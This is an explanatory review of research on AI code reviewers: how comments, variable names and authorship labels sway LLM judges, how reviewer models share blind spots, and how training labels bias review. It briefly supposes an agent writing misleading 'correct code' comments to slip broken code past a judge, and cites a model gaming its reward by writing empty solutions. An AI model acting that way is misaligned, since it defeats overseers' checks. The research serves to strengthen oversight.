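A reviewer that doesn't favour its own code may still react to style. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took human-written solutions to beginner-level competition problems in five programming languages, one correct and one wrong for each problem. They removed the original comments, then made six kinds of change that didn't affect what the programs did. The table shows how often two of their judges rejected the Python programs.

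| Change to the program | GPT-4o rejects wrong programs | GPT-4o rejects correct programs | Gemini 2.0 Flash rejects wrong programs | Gemini 2.0 Flash rejects correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 15% | 64% | 20% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 51% | 8% | 52% | 12% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 61% | 15% | 60% | 19% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 71% | 20% | 68% | 24% |
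| Comments describing a different task | 83% | 40% | 77% | 31% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 55% | 13% | 52% | 16% |
| An extra function that never runs | 67% | 22% | 57% | 18% |

The words "correct code" made both judges miss about 12 more wrong programs in every 100, but also reject fewer correct ones. In most rows, rejections of wrong and correct programs rise or fall together, as they would if the change had moved the judge's threshold for reporting a problem. The judges' ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones changed less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reacted even more strongly to the comment, rejecting 65% of the wrong Python programs instead of 81%, and 17% of the correct ones instead of 36%.

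Such a judge might let through more broken code from an agent that habitually wrote comments saying its code handles every case. This is a conjecture, since people wrote all the programs in the experiment. The judges are also well behind current models, and a verdict of "wrong" doesn't show that a judge found the mistake. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict didn't remove the effect.

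The comments describing a different task made both judges much more suspicious, so the judges did not simply believe an inaccurate description. But this mismatch was easy to notice. A false claim that fits the task, such as one about refusing expired coupons, could still mislead a reviewer.

Moon and colleagues found that longer random variable names made judges more lenient, starting with names of only two characters. Style normalisation that replaces names with `v0` and `v1` could therefore shift a reviewer's threshold when it judges one change at a time. This matters less in paired comparisons like Barkhordar and Thapa's, because both solutions get the same kind of names.

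Cues outside the code can also affect a judge. *Bias in the Loop* left each pair of solutions unchanged and added hints to the judge's instructions, such as an appeal to authority. Several hints raised accuracy when they pointed to the better solution and lowered it when they pointed to the worse one. The largest change for a GPT-based judge came from distracting text, which reduced its accuracy at choosing between sets of unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

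Newer judges' preferences also differ from those of developers. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with those of developers who had asked for the code. In chat, the judges tended to prefer longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. Changing the order of the two options often changed a judge's choice. The study measured preferences, though, so it doesn't show that the judges would miss more defects in code with longer explanations.

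### Does the author's name matter?

Submitting the same diff from a person's account and a bot's would isolate the effect of the label, but the closest experiments change something slightly different. Moon and colleagues tested comments about the author's skill rather than whether the author is human. A comment such as "I'm new to coding" made both judges stricter, but one implying an expert had little effect. Khullar and colleagues varied the named author of a patch, with little effect on ratings, but they compared models with each other rather than with people.

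*The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared the effects of human and AI labels outside programming. People and AI models judged how well passages captured a literary style, and both groups chose AI-written passages more often when the labels falsely credited them to a human. The bias persisted when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Judging literary style depends more on taste than recognizing an obvious bug does, so the effect might be smaller for such bugs. It might still matter for borderline decisions, such as whether a slightly risky change needs more work.

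The evidence on gender doesn't come from a clean test either. Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, had people solve programming tasks with a language model, then gave their solutions to several AI reviewers. The reviewers approved 70.6% of submissions from women and 62.9% of those from men, although the two groups' code did about equally well on tests and standard quality measures. The difference was 2.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and 16.4 for Llama models hosted by Groq.

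The women and men submitted different code, so the reviewers may have reacted to real differences that the tests and measures missed. The 1,067 reviews also covered only 97 submissions, about 11 reviews each, so counting the reviews as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. A few unusually good submissions could have raised the women's approval rate across many reviews.

Janzen and colleagues then used artificial prompts, some of which introduced the author as "Jack" or "Sarah" or used stereotypically male or female wording. The prompts affected the length and style of the models' code, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a name on a reviewer either. To do that, the researchers would need to attach "Jack" and "Sarah" to the same finished code. They call their work a pilot study.

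### People look longer at code with an AI label

An experiment with human reviewers did keep the code the same. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels credited some parts to a fictional AI tool. Each of these parts carried the label for some participants and not for others, so code quality couldn't explain a difference between reviews of labeled and unlabeled code.

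Participants looked longer at code with the AI label, especially when it was complex. They spent about 15 extra seconds on one 25-line section, an increase of 60%, but the label made little difference for very short pieces. The distance their eyes jumped between points didn't change, which Khojah and colleagues take as a sign that participants were no more thorough with this code. Many participants thought they had been more thorough, while 20 of the 32 said they had judged all the code by the same criteria.

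Distrust may explain only part of the extra time. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used that prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between the two to check that the code matched the prompt. Participants might also have spent longer on code with a human author's name if it had come with a task description.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't count how many the participants found. They cite earlier work by Chandrika and colleagues, in which people who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs. That result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that looking longer helps people find bugs.

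The label also affected what some people looked for. Twelve participants said they applied different criteria to code they thought was AI-written. Those who trusted AI more tended to check whether the code was readable and consistent with the rest of the project, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logical errors. One game developer said that strange code would suggest there was a reason for it if a person had written it, but not if an AI had. Reviewers with these different expectations might find the same number of problems but miss different ones.

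## Is a reviewer built on a different model a better check?

If a model wrote the coupon line assuming that every order has a coupon, a second copy of the model may make the same assumption when it reviews the line, even in a fresh conversation, while a model from another company might not. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes this problem as correlated errors. A second check helps only where it catches something the first one missed, and two models from the same family may miss the same defects because they share a design, training data and training rewards.

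This could explain Codex's lower recall on its own code in OpenAI's test. A reviewer can also be a different model from the same family. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) distinguishes between a model checking its own answers, those of another model in its family, and those of a model from a different family.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the defects, and a defect escapes only if both miss it. Give each reviewer a 1 for every defect it misses and a 0 for every defect it catches, and let r be the correlation between the two sets of scores. Then

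P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the escape rate if the misses are independent. The second is the extra share that escapes because the reviewers tend to miss the same defects. With m = 0.3, 9% of defects escape if r is 0 and 19.5% if r is 0.5. If r is 1, 30% escape, because the second reviewer catches none of the defects the first one missed. At r = 0.5, a defect that got past the first reviewer has a 65% chance of getting past the second, compared with 30% if the misses are independent. The formula also applies when an author checks its own code before submitting it, with the author as the first reviewer.

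Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even without shared training, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose that two unrelated reviewers each miss 10% of the easy defects and 50% of the hard ones, and that half the defects are hard. Each misses 30% overall, but both miss 1% of the easy defects and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall, which gives a correlation (r) of about 0.19. A positive correlation is therefore weak evidence of a shared blind spot unless it is higher for related models than for unrelated ones.

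More reviewers can't help with a defect that none of them can recognise. According to *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), if a share p of drafts is correct and a share b of the faulty drafts has an error that every check misses, the share of approved drafts that are correct can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

With 70% of drafts correct and 20% of the faulty ones undetectable, the limit is 92%, however many checks a team adds.

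### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different models often make the same mistakes, at least on exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that would tempt anybody. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

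Models from different companies aren't always independent. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to code review. Two models that get an exam question wrong can choose different wrong answers, but two reviewers that overlook a bug make the same error, since neither comments on it. The relevant measure for review is how often both overlook the same bug.

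In another of their results, which is closer to reviewing, one model graded the others without an answer key. It gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, as a reviewer would if it shared a blind spot with the model that wrote the code.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. In its simplest form, the measure is

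similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would be expected to agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For yes-or-no verdicts from two equally accurate models, this equals r in the escape formula. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model tends to give and how strong that tendency is.

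Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers by a larger group of models to 8,707 difficult questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This bias is broader than self-preference, since the favoured model can come from another company.

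In a separate comparison of 130 models, models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more accurate. If the trend has continued, a team that pairs leading models from two companies today gets a less independent check than it might expect. But the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions tested general knowledge and reasoning rather than code.

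Two studies from 2026 estimated r for panels of AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average of 0.21 among ten judges, with stronger correlations among the most accurate ones, including judges from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 on a text-classification task. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. For two reviewers that each miss 30% of defects, the escape rate would be 9% with independent errors, but 13% and 17% respectively with these correlations. These rates are only a rough guide to code review, because the studies measured correlation across all wrong verdicts, while the formula applies to missed defects alone.

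*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) provides direct evidence that coding agents make some of the same mistakes when writing code. Ron and colleagues gave agents the same specification for a missile-defence program and tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. The shared failures occurred across different agents and programming languages, and they traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. A clearer specification might therefore prevent some mistakes that a reviewer built on another company's model would share.

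Diversity still helped, as the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs when three programs voted on each answer. However, the experiment didn't test reviewing, and a model might recognise a mistake in someone else's code even if it would have made the same mistake itself.

### Tests with code reviewers

In the most direct test, by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each reviewed its own programs and the other's. The table shows the share of 116 competitive programming problems on which the final program passed its tests.

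| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

Claude was the better reviewer of both models' code. It repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 faulty programs, while GPT-5.5 repaired 21, which would fit the idea that a different model catches errors the writer missed. The different model had no such advantage on Claude's 10 faulty programs, where each reviewer repaired 3. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's correct programs, while Claude broke 3.

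The experiment used only two models, and one was clearly better at these problems, so it can't separate the benefit of a different reviewer from the benefit of a stronger one. The instructions may also have exaggerated the damage, because the reviewer had to write out a final program every time and its mistaken objections went straight into the code. In ordinary review, the code's author could have rejected them. At least one repair also didn't involve finding a bug, since Claude fixed the program by removing formatting that had kept the test software from reading it.

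Song also tested whether two reviews catch more errors when they come from different models. The test used the same 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors, that Song had used to test fresh conversations. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85. Mixed pairs did better regardless of which runs were combined, since the worst mixed pair found 44.7% of the errors and the best Claude pair found 42.7%.

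But GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. Where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. The language mismatch in Claude's fresh reviews may also have lowered the all-Claude pair's score more than the mixed pair's.

These results give a rough estimate of r, about 0.31, for two reviewers from different companies. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 errors, but they both missed 65. The estimate covers all 30 pieces of work, only ten of which were code.

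On those ten pieces of code, Claude's F1 score was 40.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with the same information and 37.2% when it could also see the original request. With the request, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors than Claude (40.0% against 36.7%), but a smaller share of its reports matched a planted error (35.6% against 46.9%). Ten pieces are too few to settle which model is better. According to Song's logs, Claude had also planted the errors, so they are a poor test of a blind spot that it shares with the author.

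A different model can also make new kinds of mistakes. Song searched 1,995 false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers by keyword and classified 136 as claims that a feature or tool in Claude's work didn't exist. A reviewer whose training data lacks a recent feature might mistake it for an invented one. A team that uses a different model to catch calls to nonexistent functions could therefore get false alarms about real ones.

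Chance differences can also look like a benefit of diversity when researchers run each pairing only a few times. In Song's experiment, three rounds of fresh reviews by Claude found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of review systems that combine models from different families. Two versions used identical instructions in their first round, yet one found the planted defect in 15 of 24 reviews and the other in 20. The 24 reviews covered only eight cases, three times each. After Kwon corrected for this repetition, none of the differences between the systems was statistically significant.

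### AI reviewing AI on GitHub

Most AI review of agents' code on GitHub comes from the agent's own product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (August 2026) found 248,641 agent pull requests with at least one AI review, about 9% of the agent pull requests they identified. The same product reviewed 208,145 of them and a different product reviewed 45,269, with 4,773 counted in both figures because they received both kinds of review. The split depends heavily on the agent. Copilot's own reviewer accounts for 95.7% of the Copilot total, but almost all the AI reviews of Claude Code's pull requests came from other products.

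Four products had reviewed enough of both kinds of pull request to compare.

| Reviewer | Average comments on other products' pull requests | Average comments on its own product's | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 | +58% | 0.15 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 | +65% | 0.14 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 | +64% | 0.27 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 | −2% | 0.02 |

Three of the four reviewers left 58% to 65% more comments on average on their own product's work, but the effect sizes are small or negligible, so this is only weak evidence against favouritism. Copilot's effect size of 0.15 means that a random Copilot pull request would have more comments than a random one from another product in about 57 or 58 of 100 pairs, counting ties as half. A few pull requests with very many comments account for most of the difference in averages. For example, if nine pull requests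 get one comment each and a tenth gets eleven, the average is two, although the typical pull request gets one.

One product can also run several models, and two products can run the same one, but GitHub's public records seldom show which model was used. The most common pairing of different products was Copilot reviewing Codex's code, with 18,114 cases. If Copilot used an OpenAI model for many of those reviews, the code was reviewed by a model related to the one that wrote it, even though the study counts these as reviews by a different product. The figures therefore can't show whether reviewers treat related models differently.

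More comments also don't mean that a reviewer is stricter. It may have reviewed longer changes or code with more defects, or some products may review their own agent's work more often as it develops. A reviewer could leave six comments about variable names and miss the coupon crash. To measure strictness, researchers would have to give the reviewer equivalent changes and see how readily it reports a problem.

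Using the same reviewer throughout avoids some of these problems. CodeRabbit labels its comments by type, and the mix varied with the agent that wrote the code. It labelled 49.0% of its comments on Copilot's pull requests as potential issues, compared with 42.0% on Claude Code's and 29.9% on Codex's. Minor style points made up 20.5% of its comments on Codex's pull requests and 7.8% on Claude Code's. The overall link between agent and comment type was weak, and nobody checked whether the potential issues were real. The agents also worked on different tasks in different projects.

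None of these figures can show whether AI reviewers treat agents' code differently from people's, because the study has no matched group of human-written pull requests. If CodeRabbit also labelled 49% of its comments on human code as potential issues, Copilot's figure would be normal and Codex's would need explaining. The study would also need a list of known defects to show which reviewers miss more of them.

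### When a related reviewer is the better choice

A related model can still be the better reviewer if it is strong enough. Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes have one defect each and the rest are sound. The model that wrote the code has already reviewed it, missing 30% of the defects and wrongly flagging 10% of the sound changes. The team adds a second reviewer and investigates every change that either reviewer flags.

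When the two reviewers have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The table uses invented miss rates and correlations (r). The second reviewer always has a 10% false-alarm rate, and r is the same for false alarms as for misses.

| Second reviewer | Share of defects it misses | r | Defects that escape both | Sound changes flagged |
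|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60 | 80 |
| Strong, related | 20% | 0.5 | 30 | 116 |
| Weak, unrelated | 60% | 0 | 36 | 152 |
| Strong, unrelated | 20% | 0 | 12 | 152 |

A reviewer's independence helps it catch defects but increases false alarms. The strong unrelated model catches the most defects, but it adds 72 false alarms, compared with 36 for the strong related model, because it wrongly flags different correct code changes. The strong related model still lets through fewer defects than the weak unrelated one and adds fewer false alarms.

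The team could reduce false alarms by acting only when both reviewers flag a change. The strong unrelated pair would then raise false alarms on just 8 sound changes, but it would let 88 defects through, more than with no second reviewer. The related pair would let 70 through. Under this rule, independence makes reviewers miss more defects, because they agree less often on real defects as well as on false alarms.

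If the team goes back to investigating every flag, the best choice depends on how independent the other company's model is. With an r of 0, that model could miss up to 51% of the defects and still do as well as the related one, which misses 20%. With an r of 0.3, close to the estimate from Song's data, it could miss only about 30%, so it would have to be nearly as strong as the related model to be worth choosing.

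## What training data and methods keep review consistent across authors?

A team can try to train a reviewer that does equally well on code from people and agents. Training usually adjusts a model until its output matches the labels on a large set of code changes. A label might be a verdict on whether the change is defective, or the comment a good reviewer would make. If more defects go unlabeled in agents' code than in people's, the reviewer can learn to miss more of them too, even if it never sees an author's name.

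### Five sources of labels

| Source of labels | Whose code it covers | What the labels miss | How a gap could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's comments on pull requests | Mostly people's | Defects that nobody noticed or mentioned | The reviewer gets little practice on agents' mistakes |
| Injected defects | Whichever code the researchers choose | Mistakes that nobody thinks to insert | The inserted bugs resemble one kind of author's mistakes more than the other's |
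| Test results on agents' patches | Agents' | Defects that the tests don't reach | The reviewer sees no human code, or only human code that works |
| Comments that developers acted on | Both | Everything the earlier reviewer didn't mention | Developers respond differently to comments on agents' code |
| Critiques by other models | Whichever code the model reviews | Whatever that model overlooks | The new reviewer copies the old one's gap |

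Training data for code review models traditionally comes from people's review comments. In *Fine-Tuning Multilingual Language Models for Code Review*, Begolli, Aksoy and Neider (2025) used pull requests from a software company and a public collection. They labelled a block of changed lines as needing a comment if a reviewer had commented on it, and as not needing one if nobody had commented on it in the final version. The second label can be wrong, because a reviewer may have missed a problem or never read the block.

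A review comment doesn't always point to a defect either. Begolli and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 15% of comments did. Kazemi, Lamothe and McIntosh, in *Interrogative Comments Posed by Review Comment Generators*, studied comments from 2018 to 2023 on Gerrit, an open-source code review tool, and found that about 40% of the human comments were questions. In the coupon shop, "Can an order have no coupon?" might be a tactful bug report or a request for information. A model trained on such comments learns when people comment, and the code they commented on in those years was almost certainly human-written.

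Test results avoid this ambiguity, but they can still give a patch the wrong label. The shop's tests include only orders with coupons, so they would label the crashing patch as correct. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests taken from real projects can also be too strict, or unrelated to the problem the patch is meant to solve.

Adding human code to such a collection can make the reviewer less consistent. Benchmarks usually come with human solutions that pass every test, while the failing solutions all come from models. A reviewer trained on that mixture could score well by learning to treat human style as a sign of correct code. The same imbalance distorted a measurement in the experiment by Crupi and colleagues. The training set therefore needs both working and broken human code.

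Critiques by other models are cheap, and a team can collect them for any code. But if the labelling model finds 70% of the defects in human code and 50% in agents' code, a new reviewer that copies it perfectly will have the same 20-point gap, however many examples it is trained on. Models' judgments of code quality also differ from developers'. The best judges tested by Mittal and colleagues matched developers' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the kind of task, and models trained specifically to judge weren't reliably better than general ones. These were choices between two pieces of model-written code, so a labelling model might do better when it only has to detect whether there is a bug.

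### Review records differ by author

Agents now write so much code that a team could collect more review records on it, but those records differ from the ones on human code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* compared the two within the same GitHub repositories.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Share that received any review | 71% | 65% |
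| Share of reviewed pull requests that only people reviewed | 8% | 25% |
| Share of review comments written by AI | 72% | 56% |
| Share of people's comments that were commands to an AI agent | 26% | 2% |

Not counting commands and other automation messages, people left about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones. These counts still include remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). Agent pull requests are slightly more likely to have a review, but they contain much less human judgement to learn from.

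Suppose that agents and people each submit 100 defective changes. Reviewers properly read 80 of the human changes but only 40 of the agents', and notice the defect in half of those, so they comment on 40 human changes and 20 agent changes. If every uncommented change is labeled sound, 60 of the human changes and 80 of the agents' are mislabeled. A model trained on these labels that could tell the two styles apart would learn that defects are half as common in agents' code as in people's, although they are equally common.

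Training only on changes that somebody read carefully should help, but the records rarely show which changes those are. A one-word approval could follow an hour of testing or a glance at the title. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that repository studies reveal little about how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes, including how much they trust a change at first and what evidence they want.

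Comments that developers acted on have a similar problem. In the 278,790 conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, 97% were about human-written code. When a person reviewed another person's code, 47.6% of conversations led to a related change without an AI agent joining the discussion. When a person reviewed an agent's code, 17.5% led straight to a change. These two rates are not directly comparable, because the agent replied first in two thirds of the conversations about its code, and the 17.5% leaves out any changes that came after its reply.

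The definition of a successful comment can also bias training against correct comments on agents' code. Zhong and colleagues counted a comment as acted on only if the change survived into a merged pull request. That is reasonable for measuring what happened, but it would make a poor training label. If a reviewer correctly reports the coupon crash and the maintainer closes the agent's pull request in response, the comment counts as a failure. Correct comments on agents' code would be mislabeled this way more often, because maintainers merge agents' pull requests less often than people's. A reviewer trained to make only comments that people act on could then learn not to report such bugs in agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) likewise concludes that the merge outcome alone can't explain how people reviewed an agent's work.

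Restricting the data to merged pull requests would cause a different distortion. In the agent pull requests that Haider and Zimmermann examined, security was the main topic of review in 5.6% of those rejected and 3.1% of those merged. Documentation was the main topic in 6.4% of those rejected and 12.5% of those merged. An AI reviewer trained only on the merged group would see a larger share of comments about documentation and a smaller share about security than reviewers actually make.

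People also phrase their comments differently depending on whether a human or an agent wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues found that 31% of human comments on human-written code asked for clarification, compared with 17% on agent-written code. On human-written code, 11.7% of comments suggested a change without asking a question or naming a weakness, compared with 32.6% on agent-written code. A comment like "Use the discount helper here" may be all an agent needs, but a model trained on it won't learn what was wrong with the original line.

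A team also can't assume that recent comments came from people, since AI reviewers started 56% of the conversations in that study. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* removed 1,127 comments that the AIDev dataset had credited to people but automated accounts had written, along with 1,044 supposedly human pull requests. Without such cleaning, a dataset of human comments gradually becomes a dataset of other models' critiques. The extra AI comments may not bring better judgement, either. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* studied 1.02 million pull requests and found that reviews involving AI agents led to faster decisions but not to better review quality.

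### CriticGPT and the limits of inserted bugs

OpenAI had to solve a version of the labelling problem in 2024, when it trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that wrote comments on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the method. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each one as if they had caught it in review. To keep the bugs subtle, OpenAI asked them to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

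Because the contractors knew where the inserted bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. They agreed with each other more often about code with inserted bugs than about unmodified code, where nobody had a list of the mistakes. In OpenAI's automated tests, critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted bugs and bugs ChatGPT had made itself.

The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on naturally occurring ones, which were ChatGPT mistakes that a person had already spotted. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. People found the inserted bugs harder to spot, which weakened the human critiques, so the lower figure for natural bugs doesn't necessarily mean that the models were worse at finding them.

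CriticGPT's advantage over ordinary ChatGPT was greater on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT until the researchers added a search step that generated many critiques and kept the best. But the production version of ChatGPT had much more training than CriticGPT. On natural bugs too, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

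Training on inserted bugs therefore carried over to real mistakes, but unevenly. ChatGPT wrote nearly all the code, so the experiment can't show a gap between human and AI authors, but it does suggest how one could arise. Someone asked to insert a bug into the coupon code will probably change a number or reverse a condition. If agents' typical mistake is to leave out the check for discounts above 100%, a reviewer trained on the inserted bugs might learn to ignore such omissions.

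An inserted bug might also be detectable because it is a person's edit in a model's code. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models struggled, so the edits left no obvious trace. Larger models did better, perhaps because they recognised the bugs themselves. The researchers suggested training models to insert the bugs instead, which might make the bugs more like the mistakes models make.

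Insertion is useful for an authorship study because, unlike every other source of labels, it lets a researcher put the same coupon crash into a person's and an agent's version of a function, then train or test a reviewer on both.

### Verifiers on code from unfamiliar models

Most recent studies train verifiers, which estimate how likely a solution is to be correct but don't write comments. A verifier becomes a reward model when developers use its scores to train a code-writing model. Researchers have tested several verifiers on code from models whose output wasn't in the training data. These tests show whether a verifier works on code from an unfamiliar author, but all the authors are AI models.

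Shum and colleagues trained three verifiers on agents' attempts to fix real software issues, using test results as labels. One was trained on attempts by a Qwen3-Coder model whose work the verifiers would later judge, one on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and one on both. The table shows how well each verifier judged attempts by two Qwen models. As before, AUROC measures how well the scores separate correct attempts from incorrect ones. Calibration error is the average gap between a verifier's scores and the share of attempts that were correct, so lower is better.

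| Source of training attempts | AUROC, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Calibration error, Flash | AUROC, Qwen3-Coder-Max | Calibration error, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same Qwen model | 0.785 | 0.148 | 0.727 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.113 | 0.728 | 0.145 |
| Both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 0.751 | 0.082 |

The verifier trained only on Claude's attempts ranked Qwen's attempts almost as well as the one trained on Qwen's own. A verifier trained on both sets did better than either, by about 0.02. This suggests that much of what a verifier learns about one model's mistakes applies to another's.

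Calibration didn't carry over as reliably. On Qwen3-Coder-Max, calibration error more than doubled when the training attempts came from Claude. Poor calibration could produce an authorship gap even if a verifier ranks each agent's patches perfectly. Suppose it gives one agent's broken patches 0.3 and its correct ones 0.6, but gives another agent's broken patches 0.5 and its correct ones 0.8. A cutoff of 0.45 would then stop every broken patch from the first agent and none from the second.

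When the verifier had to pick the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, training on the combined set worked slightly less well than training on Qwen's attempts alone (70.2% correct choices versus 71.0%). Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse when they had more attempts to choose from. Shum and colleagues think this is because a larger pool is more likely to contain an unfamiliar attempt, and one undeserved high score is enough to make the verifier choose wrongly.

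They then tested their final verifier on OpenHands-LM-32B, a model that had supplied no training attempts. Its AUROC was 0.748, compared with 0.783 and 0.768 on the two Qwen models. Two older verifiers from other projects also did worse on OpenHands-LM than on either Qwen model, so the drop may be due to its attempts being harder to judge rather than to the verifier's unfamiliarity with them.

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) found that a verifier performed best when trained on a mix of attempts by the model it would judge and attempts by other models. *CodeScaler* (2026) tested its reward model on programs written by models outside the Qwen family. Each model wrote eight programs per competition problem, and the reward model picked one. The share of problems solved rose from 18.4% with a single attempt to 25.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and from 15.9%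 to 21.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper describes the reward model as model-agnostic. The results show that it is useful for both families, but not that it is equally accurate on them, because the possible gain depends on how often at least one of the eight programs was correct.

Some developers deliberately train on a single author. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to write solutions and to compare them, using only the model's own latest solutions so that the training data always matches what it will have to judge. This makes sense for a model that will check only its own code, but it gives no reason to expect good judgement of anyone else's. The paper also describes how a model rewarded for recognising bad solutions can start writing empty ones, which are very easy to recognise.

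### Four ways to train for consistency

Ordinary training has a built-in reason to neglect the rarer author. Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of the defects in human code and 50% of those in agents' code. If 5% of the defective examples are agents' code, overall recall is

0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 50% = 69%

and if 80% are, it is

0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 50% = 54%

The reviewer and its 20-point gap in recall between human and agents' code are the same in both cases, but the gap barely affects average recall when agents' code makes up only 5% of the data. With that mix, a change to the model that raised recall by 1 point on human code and lowered it by 10 points on agents' code would raise the average by 0.45 points. A team that trained and tested on such data would see recall fall by 15 points as agents took over most of the work, although the reviewer had not changed.

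**Mixing authors** changes the proportions. Training minimises a loss, a number that goes up when the model gives wrong or overconfident verdicts. Write L_people and L_agents for the average loss on each kind of code, and q for the share of agents' code in the training set. The objective is to minimise

(1 − q) × L_people + q × L_agents

Raising q from 0.05 to 0.5 makes mistakes on agents' code count as much as mistakes on people's.

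Mixing human and agent code in the training data can't make up for bad labels, and it works poorly when similar-looking code has different defect rates depending on who wrote it. Suppose that 10% of tidy-looking changes by people are defective, compared with 30% of those by agents. If the reviewer can't tell them apart, an equal mixture teaches it that 20% of tidy changes are defective, which is too high for people and too low for agents. If it can tell them apart, it may learn the right rates for these agents and then apply them to a new agent with different habits. The experiments with verifiers support mixing, but they mixed the outputs of different AI models, so they didn't test whether combining human and agent code makes review more consistent between the two.

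**Importance weighting** keeps the existing data and counts some examples more than others. Each change x gets the weight

w(x) = P(x in use) / P(x in training)

and training minimises the average of w(x) × loss. If sprawling, multi-file changes make up 5% of the training data but 40% of what the reviewer will see in use, each one gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. The other changes get 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63.

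Weighting the examples is the right correction when only the mix of changes has shifted, but a few heavily weighted examples make the result less certain. A common formula for the effective number of examples divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. With 1,000 examples and the weights above, it gives about 280. Weighting can't correct for a lack of multi-file changes if the training data contains none at all.

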